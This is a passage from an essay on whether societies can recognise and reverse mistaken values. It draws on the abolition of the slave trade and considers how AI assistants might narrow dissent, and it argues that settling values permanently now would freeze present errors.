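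The continuity reply is right that circularity alone doesn't discredit the later judges. But the campaigners against slavery had more than inherited standards to rely on. Enslaved people knew from experience what slavery was, and some of them, such as Olaudah Equiano, published accounts of it. Quakers had turned against slavery while most other Christians still accepted it. Campaigners could show that the trade conflicted with their opponents' other beliefs. Parliament was able to abolish the trade in 1807, after decades of argument and centuries of suffering. People corrected the mistake from inside their culture because some could still recognise it and some still had the power to act.

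So the case does depend largely on whether errors remain visible and reversible, though both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. People could see that their values had changed without seeing that the change might be a mistake. The assembly of 2066 could read everything we have written about family life and be no more persuaded than most modern readers are by Victorian praise of chastity. To recognize a possible error, it would need to hear complaints that its own standards gave it some reason to take seriously. These might come from people who said they were lonely, or from communities that had lived differently and could explain what the others had lost.

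AI threatens some of these sources of complaint, because private conversations have no witnesses and similar assistants may leave fewer communities with a different outlook. Other sources remain, at least for now, since people still suffer, quarrel with their children and meet foreigners. Assistants can also help people find inconsistencies in their own views, as the abolitionists did for their opponents. Whether the worry holds therefore depends on how much of people's contact with other points of view ends up going through AI assistants.

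A society might see clearly that it had made a mistake and still be unable to reverse it, for example because elders who never died controlled its institutions. The circularity objection is most serious when a society relies on its own approval to justify an irreversible step. An assembly that can reconsider its decision in 2090 may hear from people who disagree, but a permanent decision makes the assembly's current standards final.

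### Would it help to decide now?

If people tried to settle hard questions about values now, before AI could distort their standards, they would still be relying on standards formed by parents, schools, churches and television. AI may already have influenced those standards too, since more than a billion people use assistants every week. If Europeans had settled their values permanently in 1700, they would have made slavery and the subjection of women permanent too, and nothing guarantees that our own blind spots are smaller.

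Deciding now would also give one generation power over all the later ones. Carlsmith points out that even if the process were global and democratic, the participants would be a tiny fraction of the people who had to live with the result. They would be in much the same position as Lewis's Conditioners, however good their intentions. An early decision would therefore avoid AI's future influence by making present errors as hard to correct as possible.

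Postponement is better if the questions stay open. But keeping them open requires some decisions about values now, such as how much dissent to protect and which steps to forbid until later. MacAskill acknowledges that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in. People also can't postpone the answers that assistants give in the meantime. The swimmer who wonders whether to give up her sport for her brother wants advice tonight, and if she asks an assistant, its reply will give some weight to loyalty and some to ambition.
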